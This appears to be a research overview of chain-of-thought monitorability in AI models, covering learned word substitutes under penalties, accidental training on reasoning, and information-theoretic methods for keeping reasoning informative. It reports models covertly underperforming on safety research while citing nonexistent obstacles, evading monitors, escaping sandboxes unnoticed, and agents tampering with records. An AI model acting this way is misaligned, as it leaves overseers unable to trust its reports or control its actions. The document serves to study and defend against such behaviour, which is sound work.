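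The researchers chose tasks that a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, solves much better with written reasoning, and penalized it whenever the reasoning contained words from a forbidden list. In one task, the model had to multiply two numbers without using ordinary terms for multiplication. It kept solving the problem the same way but learned a substitute for the forbidden terms, then another when the researchers added more terms to the list, and a third when the list had grown to about 70 entries.

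In another task, the model had to track which side of a coin was showing through a series of flips. It again learned substitutes for the forbidden words and answered 98 percent of 320 questions correctly. To check whether the substitutes carried information, Skaf and colleagues started the model's reasoning with a fixed substitute, regardless of which side was showing. Accuracy fell to about 55 percent, roughly what one would expect if the model relied on the inserted word, which would be right about half the time. When they started the reasoning with the same text but no substitute, accuracy stayed at 98 percent.

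In a third task, the model had to reason about what characters in a story know and was penalised for using particular characters' names. The trained model also disguised names that had never appeared in training. This is the most worrying of the three results, because a developer who penalises something harmless, such as rude language, might teach the model a general habit of disguise that it later applies to something dangerous.

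However, the monitor was very weak because it only searched for listed words, and a person reading the text could often have worked out what the substitutes meant. Skaf and colleagues note that a stronger monitor may be able to understand reasoning that is hidden from a weaker one. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) reports that models find it much harder to learn hidden reasoning that also looks innocuous. The coin experiment therefore shows that training can separate words from their usual meanings, but it does not show that a model can hide a long argument inside an ordinary-looking one.

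### Pressure that comes through the output

A developer can change a model's reasoning without ever penalising it, because the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer. Zhou and Tao cite Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026), who found that supervising only the outputs can make models obscure their reasoning, including on tasks other than the one used in training. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes another way this could happen, in which a model reaches high-reward answers more easily by avoiding lines of thought that tend to end in bad ones. Suppose a model that writes "I could fake this result" usually goes on to fake it. If a grader that doesn't see the reasoning punishes the fakes it recognises, training discourages the sentence as well as the fake.

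Limits on length add to the pressure, because a model with less room to write has a reason to leave things out.

A model's reasoning can also omit a learned behaviour simply because the behaviour doesn't need written reasoning. In *Do models say what they learn?*, researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to decide loan applications by a crude bias, such as approving every Canadian. The model learned to decide entirely by nationality or gender but rarely mentioned either as a factor. The researchers hadn't penalised it for mentioning them, but checking an applicant's nationality takes no written steps.

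The KL penalty accompanied honesty in Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments, but it may make a model's written reasoning less honest. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, describe two training runs in which they told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit those weaknesses. Both models learned to do so anyway. The model trained without a KL penalty disclosed this in its reasoning, but the one trained with the penalty wrote reasoning that didn't match what it did. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* also reports that such mismatches were more frequent with the penalty in Olmo, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters.

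One explanation is that the original models, when asked not to cheat, would have written innocent reasoning. The KL penalty discourages departures from that text, but the cheat may take only a few words and brings a large reward. If so, the penalty keeps the reasoning looking the same while the behavior changes. These runs also had no detector to penalize cheating, which could be why the models differed from Taufeeque and colleagues' honest ones. With so few runs, chance could also explain the result.

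Ordinary large-scale training does not seem to have dramatically changed monitorability as of late 2025. OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose early and then changed little. OpenAI cautions that these are only two data points and that much larger runs might behave differently.

### When developers exposed the reasoning by accident

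Both Anthropic and OpenAI have said they avoid training on reasoning text. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the safety report for Claude Opus 4.5 confirming that it had continued this practice. Korbak, Carroll and Baker referred to OpenAI's ongoing commitment not to apply training pressure directly to reasoning text when they announced tests that would begin with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Both companies later found that they had trained on reasoning text by mistake.

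Anthropic disclosed in its April 2026 report that a technical error gave the program that computes rewards access to the reasoning in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The program sometimes included models that score responses by preference. The error was confined to office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Separately, filters with access to the reasoning had selected some of the example transcripts used in an earlier stage of training.

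Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed the model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the error somewhat affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. Its main reassuring evidence is a test in which researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. This is good evidence against hidden content of the kind Skaf and colleagues produced, since a paraphrase would normally destroy it. The test can't detect omissions, because a paraphrase of incomplete reasoning is also incomplete. It also used mathematics problems, which are at most a small part of what the error affected.

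*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the non-profit AI safety group Redwood Research, lists two earlier incidents. A different technical error had exposed reasoning to scoring in less than 0.01 percent of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Reasoning had also been open to scoring during the training of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid it. That makes it unclear what practice Anthropic was continuing with Opus 4.5.

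Redwood argues that inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward program received would probably have caught the largest error. If 8 percent of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 random ones include none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would find an error affecting 0.01 percent of episodes only about 1 percent of the time. For such rare errors, Redwood suggests an automatic test that alters the reasoning in a record, leaves everything else the same and checks whether the reward changes. It estimates that a reasonably reliable process would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

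The critique also praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI then built a system to scan its past training runs and found that some of its graders (language models that score responses) had also been reading the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's account. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of the attempts.

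OpenAI found no measurable difference between the scores graders gave with and without access to the reasoning. The models' monitorability also stayed about the same through the affected stages. OpenAI repeated the training for a second model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again saw no effect on monitorability, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also ran further experiments, nearly all of which put pressure on the reasoning in more samples than the training of any released model had. The properties of the text that OpenAI measured did not change in these experiments.

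Redwood's reviewer writes that this removed about 80 percent of the concern the news had raised. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for these measurements to detect. Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3 percent of the time even if neither sees the reasoning, so comparing graders could easily miss a 1 percent effect.

The reviewer considers a case in which the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1 percent of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. The model could then learn to stop mentioning it while its general monitorability score stayed constant. The grader would have penalized 1.5 percent × 0.1 percent of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) If the whole run involved ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses it might have, that share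 would still be 150 million tokens. Published experiments on how quickly training damages monitorability are small compared with such runs, so they can't rule this scenario out. The reviewer puts the chance that the training suppressed mentions of power-seeking or similarly worrying goals at perhaps 3 percent.

Even then, the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful, but the developer would lose an early sign that the model had bad goals. Later models could also learn to leave such goals out of their reasoning, because developers train them partly on the outputs of earlier models.

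Redwood doubts that the accidents are the main influence on either company's models. In its critique of Anthropic, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models put noticeably less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do. He suspects this is largely because Claude models don't distinguish sharply between reasoning and output, so training on the output affects both. If he is right, a company could prevent every such accident and its models' reasoning would still be shaped by what graders reward in the output.

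### Should developers train on reasoning at all?

Some developers deliberately train their models on how their reasoning reads. Skaf and colleagues note that DeepSeek rewarded its models for coherent reasoning. DeepSeek also scored R1's reasoning for harmlessness, and MiniMax trained the reasoning of its M1 model heavily against a reward model. Companies that show reasoning to customers have a commercial motive to make it presentable.

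One argument for training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning is that it allows *process supervision*, which means rewarding the steps of a solution as well as the result. If only the result is rewarded, a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model reached it by sound work, a lucky guess or an undetected cheat. Judging the steps could teach the model to work properly, and perhaps to behave well when nobody can check the result.

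The Frontier Model Forum's brief advises developers, other things being equal, not to train reasoning to "look nice". It declines to recommend that they publish reasoning, because publication would create pressure to tidy it. But it allows that future research may show process supervision to be the right approach, even if it makes models harder to monitor.

Whether training a model against a monitor is worthwhile depends on what happens to the misconduct the monitor catches. Suppose a model cheats on 200 of 1,000 tasks and the monitor catches 90 percent of the cheats, leaving 20 undetected. After training against the monitor, the model cheats on only 50 tasks, but the monitor catches just 20 percent of those cheats, leaving 40 undetected. If the overseer blocks every cheat the monitor catches, the training has doubled the harm. If nobody acts on the monitor's warnings, or they come too late,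 the training has cut the harm by three quarters.

Greenblatt's critique gives some reason to think the damage would be limited. He expects training against reasoning mostly to make a model less inclined to write down thoughts it could do without, and to do less to help it think without writing. Anthropic makes a related claim about Mythos Preview, that if the reasoning text omits some information, the model probably isn't benefiting from extended reasoning about it. On this view, casual admissions would disappear from the reasoning before long, difficult plans did. Skaf and colleagues' substitutes are a counterexample, though a simple one.

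To settle the dispute, researchers would need to train matched models with and without rewards for their reasoning, and measure behavior with a check that isn't used in training, as Zhou and Tao did with their hidden tests. They would also need to measure what share of the remaining misconduct a fresh monitor catches, because results from the training monitor will look good whether the model stops misbehaving or learns to hide it. Zhou and Tao's results show that one run per setting isn't enough. If process supervision reduced undetected cheating, and kept doing so as training continued, the case against it would be much weaker.

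Measuring a change in rare statements would require a larger study. If a dangerous goal appears in 0.1 percent of the records from a model trained without the extra reward, researchers would have to read about 3,000 records to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and many more to show that training had made it rarer.

The dispute matters less where a developer can repair the task reward. If hidden tests cut the reward for cheating in the opening example from 1 to 0.3, honest work, at 0.4, would score higher regardless of how the model described its actions. Anthropic reports that when it detects cheating during training, it looks for and corrects the faulty reward or the weakness in the environment, and that it keeps its monitors out of the reward so that they can still serve as an independent test.

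## The decline in chain-of-thought monitorability measured in 2026

Keeping a monitor out of the reward protects a model's reasoning from one kind of pressure. But in 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that newer models were harder to monitor than older ones, and OpenAI does not think that direct training on reasoning text explains the change in its own models. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

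### Two reasons to expect a visible plan

Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons why a model's reasoning might reveal misbehaviour. The first is that the architecture limits how many dependent steps a model can take without writing them out, so a long enough chain of steps has to go through the text. The second is that models may tend to write down what they intend even when they don't need to. Training can change this tendency more easily than the architectural limit, so monitoring should be more dependable on hard tasks than on easy ones.

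Dhoot, a research fellow, repeated a test of the necessity argument on eleven models. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones. When a hint took real computation to use, they worked through it in their written reasoning, where a monitor could read it.

In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) said that models struggle to leave information out of their reasoning even when told to. Besides direct and indirect training pressure, he listed two threats to monitorability: the text could drift away from legible English, and new designs could move the reasoning out of text altogether.

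Researchers use a different measurement for each part of the argument.

| Question | Measurement | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| How hard a task can the model do without writing? | No-CoT capability | Harmful plans need no written steps |
| Can the model keep chosen content out of its reasoning? | CoT controllability | It usually succeeds when told to |
| Does a monitor catch misbehaviour in practice? | Monitorability tests | The monitor misses many cases |

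The first two measure abilities that a model might never use to hide anything. Monitorability tests come closer to measuring what an overseer wants to know, but they cover only the situations the experimenters thought to set up.

### Scoring a monitor

In December 2025, OpenAI introduced a set of monitorability tests, which *Monitoring Monitorability* divides into three types. In an intervention test, the experimenters change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change affected the answer. In a process test, the monitor has to work out how the model solved a problem. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to tell whether the result has a certain property, for instance whether the model cheated.

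The score combines two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is the share of misbehaviour that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of honest work that it does not flag. The score is the product of the two rates, so a monitor that flags 80 of 100 records of cheating and 10 of 100 records of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, although the average of its two rates is 0.5. One that flags half the records at random scores 0.25.

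The score weights missed cheats and false alarms equally, which an overseer may not want. A monitor that catches 60 percent of cheats with no false alarms scores 0.6, as does one that catches every cheat but flags 40 percent of honest work. If 100 of 10,000 tasks involve cheating, the first monitor misses 40 cheats, while the second catches all 100 but also sends 3,960 honest tasks for review.

OpenAI distinguishes three types of monitor by what they read, which affects what they can catch. A *CoT-only* monitor reads the input and the model's reasoning. An *action-only* monitor reads the input, the output, the tool calls and their results. A *full-context* monitor, the type OpenAI uses in production, reads everything the other two do.

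A monitor can catch far more sabotage when it can read the agent's reasoning. The 2026 tests in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a monitor, which had to judge records of possible sabotage without writing any reasoning of its own. At a false-alarm rate of 1.5 percent, it caught 54 percent of the sabotage from the actions alone and 99 percent when it could also read the agent's reasoning.

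### Obeying instructions about reasoning

A model that can follow instructions about what its reasoning may contain could also leave out what a monitor is looking for. Korbak and colleagues tested this ability in CoT-Control, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Models had to solve problems while obeying a restriction on their reasoning, such as not using a certain word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed such restrictions 2.7 percent of the time in its reasoning and 61.9 percent of the time in its output, so it could evidently understand the instructions.

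Larger models were somewhat better at controlling their chains of thought. Control worsened with longer reasoning and more post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from text. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them did not fix their poor control. These results were reassuring in March because developers were mostly planning longer reasoning and more post-training.

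Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a very different result. Among reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the limit in 60.9 percent, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Comparing these three models is fairer than comparing Astra with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the length of the reasoning is roughly constant. Even so, Astra controlled its reasoning about as well as Claude had controlled its output.

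A longer text gives a model more chances to slip. If the risk were the same in every stretch of text, a model that succeeded on 60.9 percent of 1,000-token texts would succeed on fewer than 1 percent of texts ten times as long. The real relationship is unlikely to be so simple, but the UK institute also found that recent models have trouble obeying such instructions when their reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. But Astra tends to need less text than Sol for the same work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, points out that a comparison at equal length therefore understates Astra's advantage.

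Astra was not the first model with this much control. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any other current model, and that nobody noticed at its release because CoT-Control didn't exist yet. Part of the apparently sudden decline in 2026 may therefore reflect when people began measuring it. The timing can't explain the difference between Sol and Astra, because OpenAI measured both in the same way.

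OpenAI also prompted Astra to make its reasoning easier or harder to monitor. Monitors caught less of Astra's cheating when OpenAI asked for less monitorable reasoning, but no more than usual when it asked for more monitorable reasoning. Developers apparently can't reverse the decline in monitorability through prompting alone.

### Harder problems without any writing

The UK institute measures no-CoT capability with mathematics problems, rating their difficulty by how long a person would need to solve them. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the institute's December findings, reports that Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. No previously tested model had solved problems rated above about 6 minutes.

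A jump of this size would matter a great deal for monitoring. If a piece of sabotage took as much planning as a 15-minute maths problem, a model with a 6-minute limit would have to write down some of the plan, while a model with a 40-minute limit could in principle write down none of it. But planning sabotage is different from solving maths problems, and nobody has shown that a model's limit is the same for both.

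The result could also be inflated. Before Astra's release in September, the institute had little time for testing and estimated a limit of about 30 minutes. It warned of possible *contamination*, in which the model sees the test problems, or close copies of them, during training. Astra could then have recalled some answers without computing them. The higher figure in December does not remove this doubt alone, and a better check is whether Astra also improved on other kinds of problem.

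*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used 37 benchmarks to estimate the model's *50% time horizon* without chain of thought, which is the human working time at which it succeeds on half the tasks. The estimate was between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes, which agrees with the institute's first estimate.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Astra's estimated horizon depends heavily on an untested assumption. Astra got at least 98 percent right on ten of the benchmarks, and there were too few long tasks to show where it would begin to fail. A curve fitted to the short-answer benchmarks put the horizon at 2.5 hours, with a very large margin of error. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This brought the estimate down to about 20 minutes. With three imaginary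 benchmarks it would have been 39 minutes, and with one, just over an hour.

The raw scores do not have this problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without written reasoning.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64 | 89 |
| Abstract grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1 | 55 |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63 | 100 |
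| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Encoding hidden messages | 74 | 75 |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks. Contamination may have raised some of these scores, but it is unlikely to explain gains across so many different tasks. Astra can therefore do more without writing out its reasoning, even if the 40-minute figure is wrong. On each of the four tests that involved hidden messages, Astra scored within 5 points of GPT-5.5, so it was not noticeably better at this skill.

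The researchers had not expected such a change so soon. Using data up to April 2026, they had forecast that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

### What monitors caught and missed

OpenAI tested Astra under ordinary conditions and under adversarial ones, in which it pushed the model to evade monitoring. Under ordinary conditions, Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. This is partly because Astra writes less, but brevity isn't the whole explanation, since The Stack, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI as finding lower full-context monitorability "across most output token lengths".

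When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*, the model could evade even monitors built to detect it. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly. Astra also sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors in sabotage tests. In some cases it tried to evade monitoring after learning only that a monitor was present, which Sol had not done.

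OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Mowshowitz objects that a less monitorable model may receive fewer flags for the same behaviour. If Sol and Astra each misbehaved on 100 tasks, and the monitor caught 90 of Sol's cases but only 45 of Astra's, flags would halve without any improvement in alignment. Nothing published suggests that OpenAI's full-context monitor became half as effective on ordinary coding tasks, so some of the improvement is probably real. Its size is uncertain, and OpenAI later revised the system card to advise readers to consider the limits of its monitoring when interpreting the alignment results.

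Test results are also harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. In 96 percent of episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网 reports, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. If a model behaves better when it expects an evaluator, a low rate of misbehaviour in tests may not carry over to ordinary use.

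Monitors that ignore the reasoning can also fail. The UK institute told models to escape a simulated *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. A newer model, which the institute identifies only as DERWENT, reached 32 percent.

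The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of episodes in which Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model got out unnoticed in about 16 percent of all episodes. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so neither escape rate predicts how often this would happen with the released product. The test measures how much an action-only monitor would miss if a model did try.

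In the institute's May report, which drew on interviews with 25 experts, Taylor and colleagues warned that the foundations of oversight would probably erode. Taylor personally thought at the time that oversight was still fairly good, since people could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did something bad. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that some properties that make systems monitorable were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

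### Poor work that looked like honest failure

A model was soon found to sandbag without being instructed to. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes how Astra did worse on some safety research and did not disclose it. Employees had noticed the model dropping working solutions and citing obstacles that did not exist.

OpenAI gave Astra matched coding tasks and changed the description of their purpose to measure the effect. Astra completed about 16 percent of the graded items when the work appeared to be research on making AI more capable, but about 10 percent when it appeared to be safety research, a drop of more than a third. Changing the description made almost no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's results.

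The company's monitors missed most of this. Neither of Korbak and colleagues' two reasons offers much protection here, because a model doesn't need a long chain of reasoning to do less than it could. The result also looks like an honest failure, and a monitor that reads one record can't detect that the same model would have done better if the task had been described differently. OpenAI found the gap by comparing results across matched tasks, which requires no access to the reasoning.

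The poor work tended to occur on tasks the model had ethical doubts about. Some of the research involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI accepts that the model would arguably have been right to refuse many such requests openly. The serious problem for an overseer is that it did not. The gap widened during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find out exactly why.

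### Why monitorability fell

OpenAI's researchers at first attributed Astra's lower monitorability mainly to a jump in intelligence. Korbak, then at the company, ruled out direct pressure on the reasoning and changes in architecture as the main causes. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gave a more complicated account that separates the causes of no-CoT capability from those of controllability.

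No-CoT capability rises as a model's *perplexity* falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th of N tokens in a text, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ).

A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity during *pretraining*, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. One plausible reason for the link is that people often write down a result without the steps that led to it. To predict the result, a model has to do those steps internally.

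draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation and asks all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. If the link is causal, monitorability will be hard to protect, because lower perplexity is one of the main things developers pay for when they build a bigger model.

Perplexity may not account for all of Astra's improvement, however. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of draganover's post, states that Astra's result on one benchmark lies about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend for earlier models. OpenAI's own trend line included Astra, which pulled the line towards Astra's result and made the model look more typical than it was. An AI-written summary is a poor source for an exact figure, but the point about the trend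 line is sound.

Recurrent depth is an obvious candidate for explaining the rest of the decline. A model with this design runs the same text through some of its layers more than once before it writes anything, so it can take more steps that build on each other without writing them out. This weakens the necessity argument, which holds that models must write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so a press report that Astra used the technique caused alarm.

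Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability.

Pachocki's answer rules out a model that reasons at great length without writing. But it compares Astra with GPT-4, while the relevant comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol was about as deep as GPT-4, Astra could be up to twice as deep as Sol. Doubling the number of internal steps might let a model solve problems that take a person twice as long, but the gain could also be smaller or larger. OpenAI could settle the matter by training two otherwise identical models, one with recurrent depth and one without, and publishing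 their scores.

In March, the CoT-Control study found that additional post-training was associated with less control over reasoning, but in November OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning can increase control. Korbak said that controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, unlike with earlier models. The March and November results could both be correct because they concern different models, so it would be a mistake to treat either as a general law about reinforcement learning.

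Pachocki offers a possible explanation for the decline. Newer models train in more complicated settings, where they communicate with people and other AI systems and use tools while they reason. Developers have to supervise much of that communication, which blurs the boundary between supervised output and unsupervised reasoning. Training would then put indirect pressure on the reasoning, even though no grader reads it as reasoning.

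OpenAI found that training on text written by other models can also increase a model's control over its reasoning. One possible mechanism is that the text includes carefully managed reasoning, which the new model learns to imitate.

Mowshowitz accepts that greater capability explains much of the decline but doubts that it explains all of it. Given Astra's general ability, he would have expected it to solve 5- to 9-minute problems without writing out its reasoning, not 30-minute ones. Shortly after Astra's release in September, he argued that reinforcement learning had reduced control over reasoning in OpenAI's March study, but that control was now rising as OpenAI did more reinforcement learning. He also points out that monitorability fell most in tests involving destructive actions, sabotage and health questions, where a model's reasoning could count against it, and barely fell in some other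 tests.

The expected range of 5 to 9 minutes is a judgement based on a trend, and contamination could account for some of the excess. The pattern across tests is suggestive, but a capable model may also be able to do these tasks with little writing. His argument about training is more convincing, and OpenAI's November study largely supports it, since it names reinforcement learning, model-generated data and architecture as well as better pretraining. The study doesn't break down how much each contributed to Astra.

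Direct training on reasoning can have this effect. Google reported an experiment in the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes. In a small training run where the scoring could take the reasoning into account, the share of cheats the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the scoring couldn't, the model kept mentioning cheating about as often. OpenAI denies that direct pressure caused Astra's decline. Outsiders can't check this, and the accidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic show that a company can be wrong about what its graders are given.

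How developers can restore monitorability depends on which explanation is right. Mowshowitz considers capability alone the worst possibility, because a developer could then restore monitorability only by building a less capable model. If reinforcement learning and training data caused much of the change in controllability, developers can alter them, and Anwar and colleagues have already proposed an extra training stage to make reasoning more informative.

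### Where monitoring still worked

Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions remained much harder to evade than monitors that saw only the reasoning. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, Astra mostly failed to evade close monitoring of its actions, even when given step-by-step guidance for the forbidden task. OpenAI now runs a full-context monitor whenever customers use Astra with tools, which takes considerable computing power.

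Tasks that require a lot of reasoning also remained visible to monitors. OpenAI asked Astra to solve an extra mathematics problem during another task without alerting the monitor. Astra could solve these problems, but a full-context monitor checking for irrelevant mathematics detected them every time. OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little written reasoning.

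Mowshowitz is right that this inference goes too far. He imagines a revolutionary who knows that the police read his notebook. The revolutionary can't write down the plot, but he can still use the notebook for train times and prices. Similarly, a model could write out the innocent parts of a long task and leave out only the incriminating step. The mathematics test doesn't cover this case, because its whole additional task was forbidden and the monitor knew what to look for.

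The UK institute's sandbox tests had a similar result for actions. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated operations, even though it could not read the reasoning. A longer series of actions gives a monitor more to detect, so the 45 percent figure from the weakest sandbox would be a poor predictor of the result in a well-protected one.

Reasoning text has also remained useful after real incidents. OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with their own records and to weaken monitoring of the company's internal work. Their reasoning was still transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that they had altered it. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems, said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' reasoning.

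The institute expects monitoring to remain useful where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. OpenAI has said it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond a limit, which it has not specified, unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. Constantin explains that under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, developers file a report with the EU's AI Office containing the monitorability results that the 2025 paper requested.

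## Methods for keeping chain-of-thought informative

Filing reports with a regulator can reveal that monitorability is falling, but doesn't restore it. Researchers have tried to restore monitorability by training models to write more informative reasoning, and by training monitors to extract more information from the reasoning that models already write.

### When a monitor can succeed

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) worked out what reasoning must contain for any monitor to be able to use it. They released the paper in February, eight months before *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They use X for the question, Z for the reasoning, O for the output and Y for the property a monitor looks for, such as whether a program cheats. They assume that Y depends only on X and O.

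They define the *uplift* δ as the accuracy an ideal monitor gains by reading the reasoning as well as the question, and prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y;Z|X)),

where I(Y;Z|X) is the information that the reasoning gives about the property beyond what the question already gives. The formula uses natural logarithms, so one bit counts as about 0.69. If the reasoning carries 0.005 units of information about cheating, reading it can improve accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If it carries none, reading it is useless. The bound says nothing about very informative text, because above 0.5 units it exceeds 100 points.

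A second result splits the information that reasoning gives about the output into two parts:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|X,Y).

A model's reasoning can contain a lot of information about its output but none about the property being monitored. For example, it might list the variable names the model will use in a program but give no hint of whether the program will cheat. Informative reasoning is therefore necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. Reasoning that the model needs in order to solve the task is not sufficient either, since the steps it needs may not be relevant to the monitored property.

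Real monitors fall short of the ideal one for two reasons. An *information gap* arises when the monitor misinterprets how the reasoning relates to the output, for example because the model uses words in a private sense. *Elicitation error* arises when the monitor would misjudge the output even with full knowledge of it. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for now, because current models are poor at hiding messages in their reasoning. They count cases where a monitor accepts a misleading rationalisation as elicitation error, which would include the monitor that Shiromani and Richter misled with innocent rewrites.

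If a model develops a private code in its chain of thought, a copy of the same model makes the best monitor, because it interprets the text in the same way and so gets the same information from it. But the copy can still misjudge what it reads, and a developer would have to trust it to report what it finds.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Both papers propose a reward for I(O;Z|X), the information that the reasoning gives about the output. The model makes several attempts at each question x, each with its own reasoning z and output o. The reward for one attempt is

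r = [log P(o | x, z) − log(average of P(o | x, z′))] / length of o,

where the average covers the reasoning texts z′ from all the attempts at that question. An attempt scores well if the model is much likelier to produce its output after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from other attempts. The calculation uses only the model's own probabilities, so it needs no labels and no monitor.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a programming problem. In the first, it writes that it will copy the expected answer and then does so. The resulting program has a probability of 0.8 given that reasoning and 0.2 given the reasoning from each of the other three attempts. The average is 0.35, so the reward is log(0.8 / 0.35), or 0.83, before dividing by length. If the reasoning in all four attempts had been a generic promise to write a correct function, the program would have been equally likely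 after each, and the reward would have been zero.

In February, Anwar and colleagues added this reward to ordinary training for a model with 7 billion parameters. In one environment, the model wrote programs and could see two of the three tests. In another, it answered hard mathematics questions, and the grading software gave full marks to any negative number. When part of the reward came from a monitor, the model learned to write genuine-looking mathematics and still give a negative number, much as Baker and colleagues' model had learned to hide its cheating. The information reward reduced both cheating and concealment. It preserved monitorability about as well as a method that used the true labels to reward the model whenever a fixed monitor judged it correctly.

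The October paper turns the idea into a separate training stage, which a developer could apply to a finished model. Anwar and colleagues added a cap on the reward at the 75th percentile of each group of attempts, so that a model gains more by improving its least informative reasoning than by perfecting its best. They also added a penalty for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning. Without it, the model could raise its reward by inventing a code in which an innocent phrase stands for a particular kind of output. The information reward adjusts only how the model writes its reasoning, while the penalty applies only to how it writes its output.

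Training can make a model more monitorable in two ways. In *revelation*, the model behaves as before, but its reasoning now shows what it is doing. In *replacement*, the model adopts a different kind of reasoning and behaves differently as a result.

### Three damaged models

To test the method, Anwar and colleagues first made three models harder to monitor, each in a different way.

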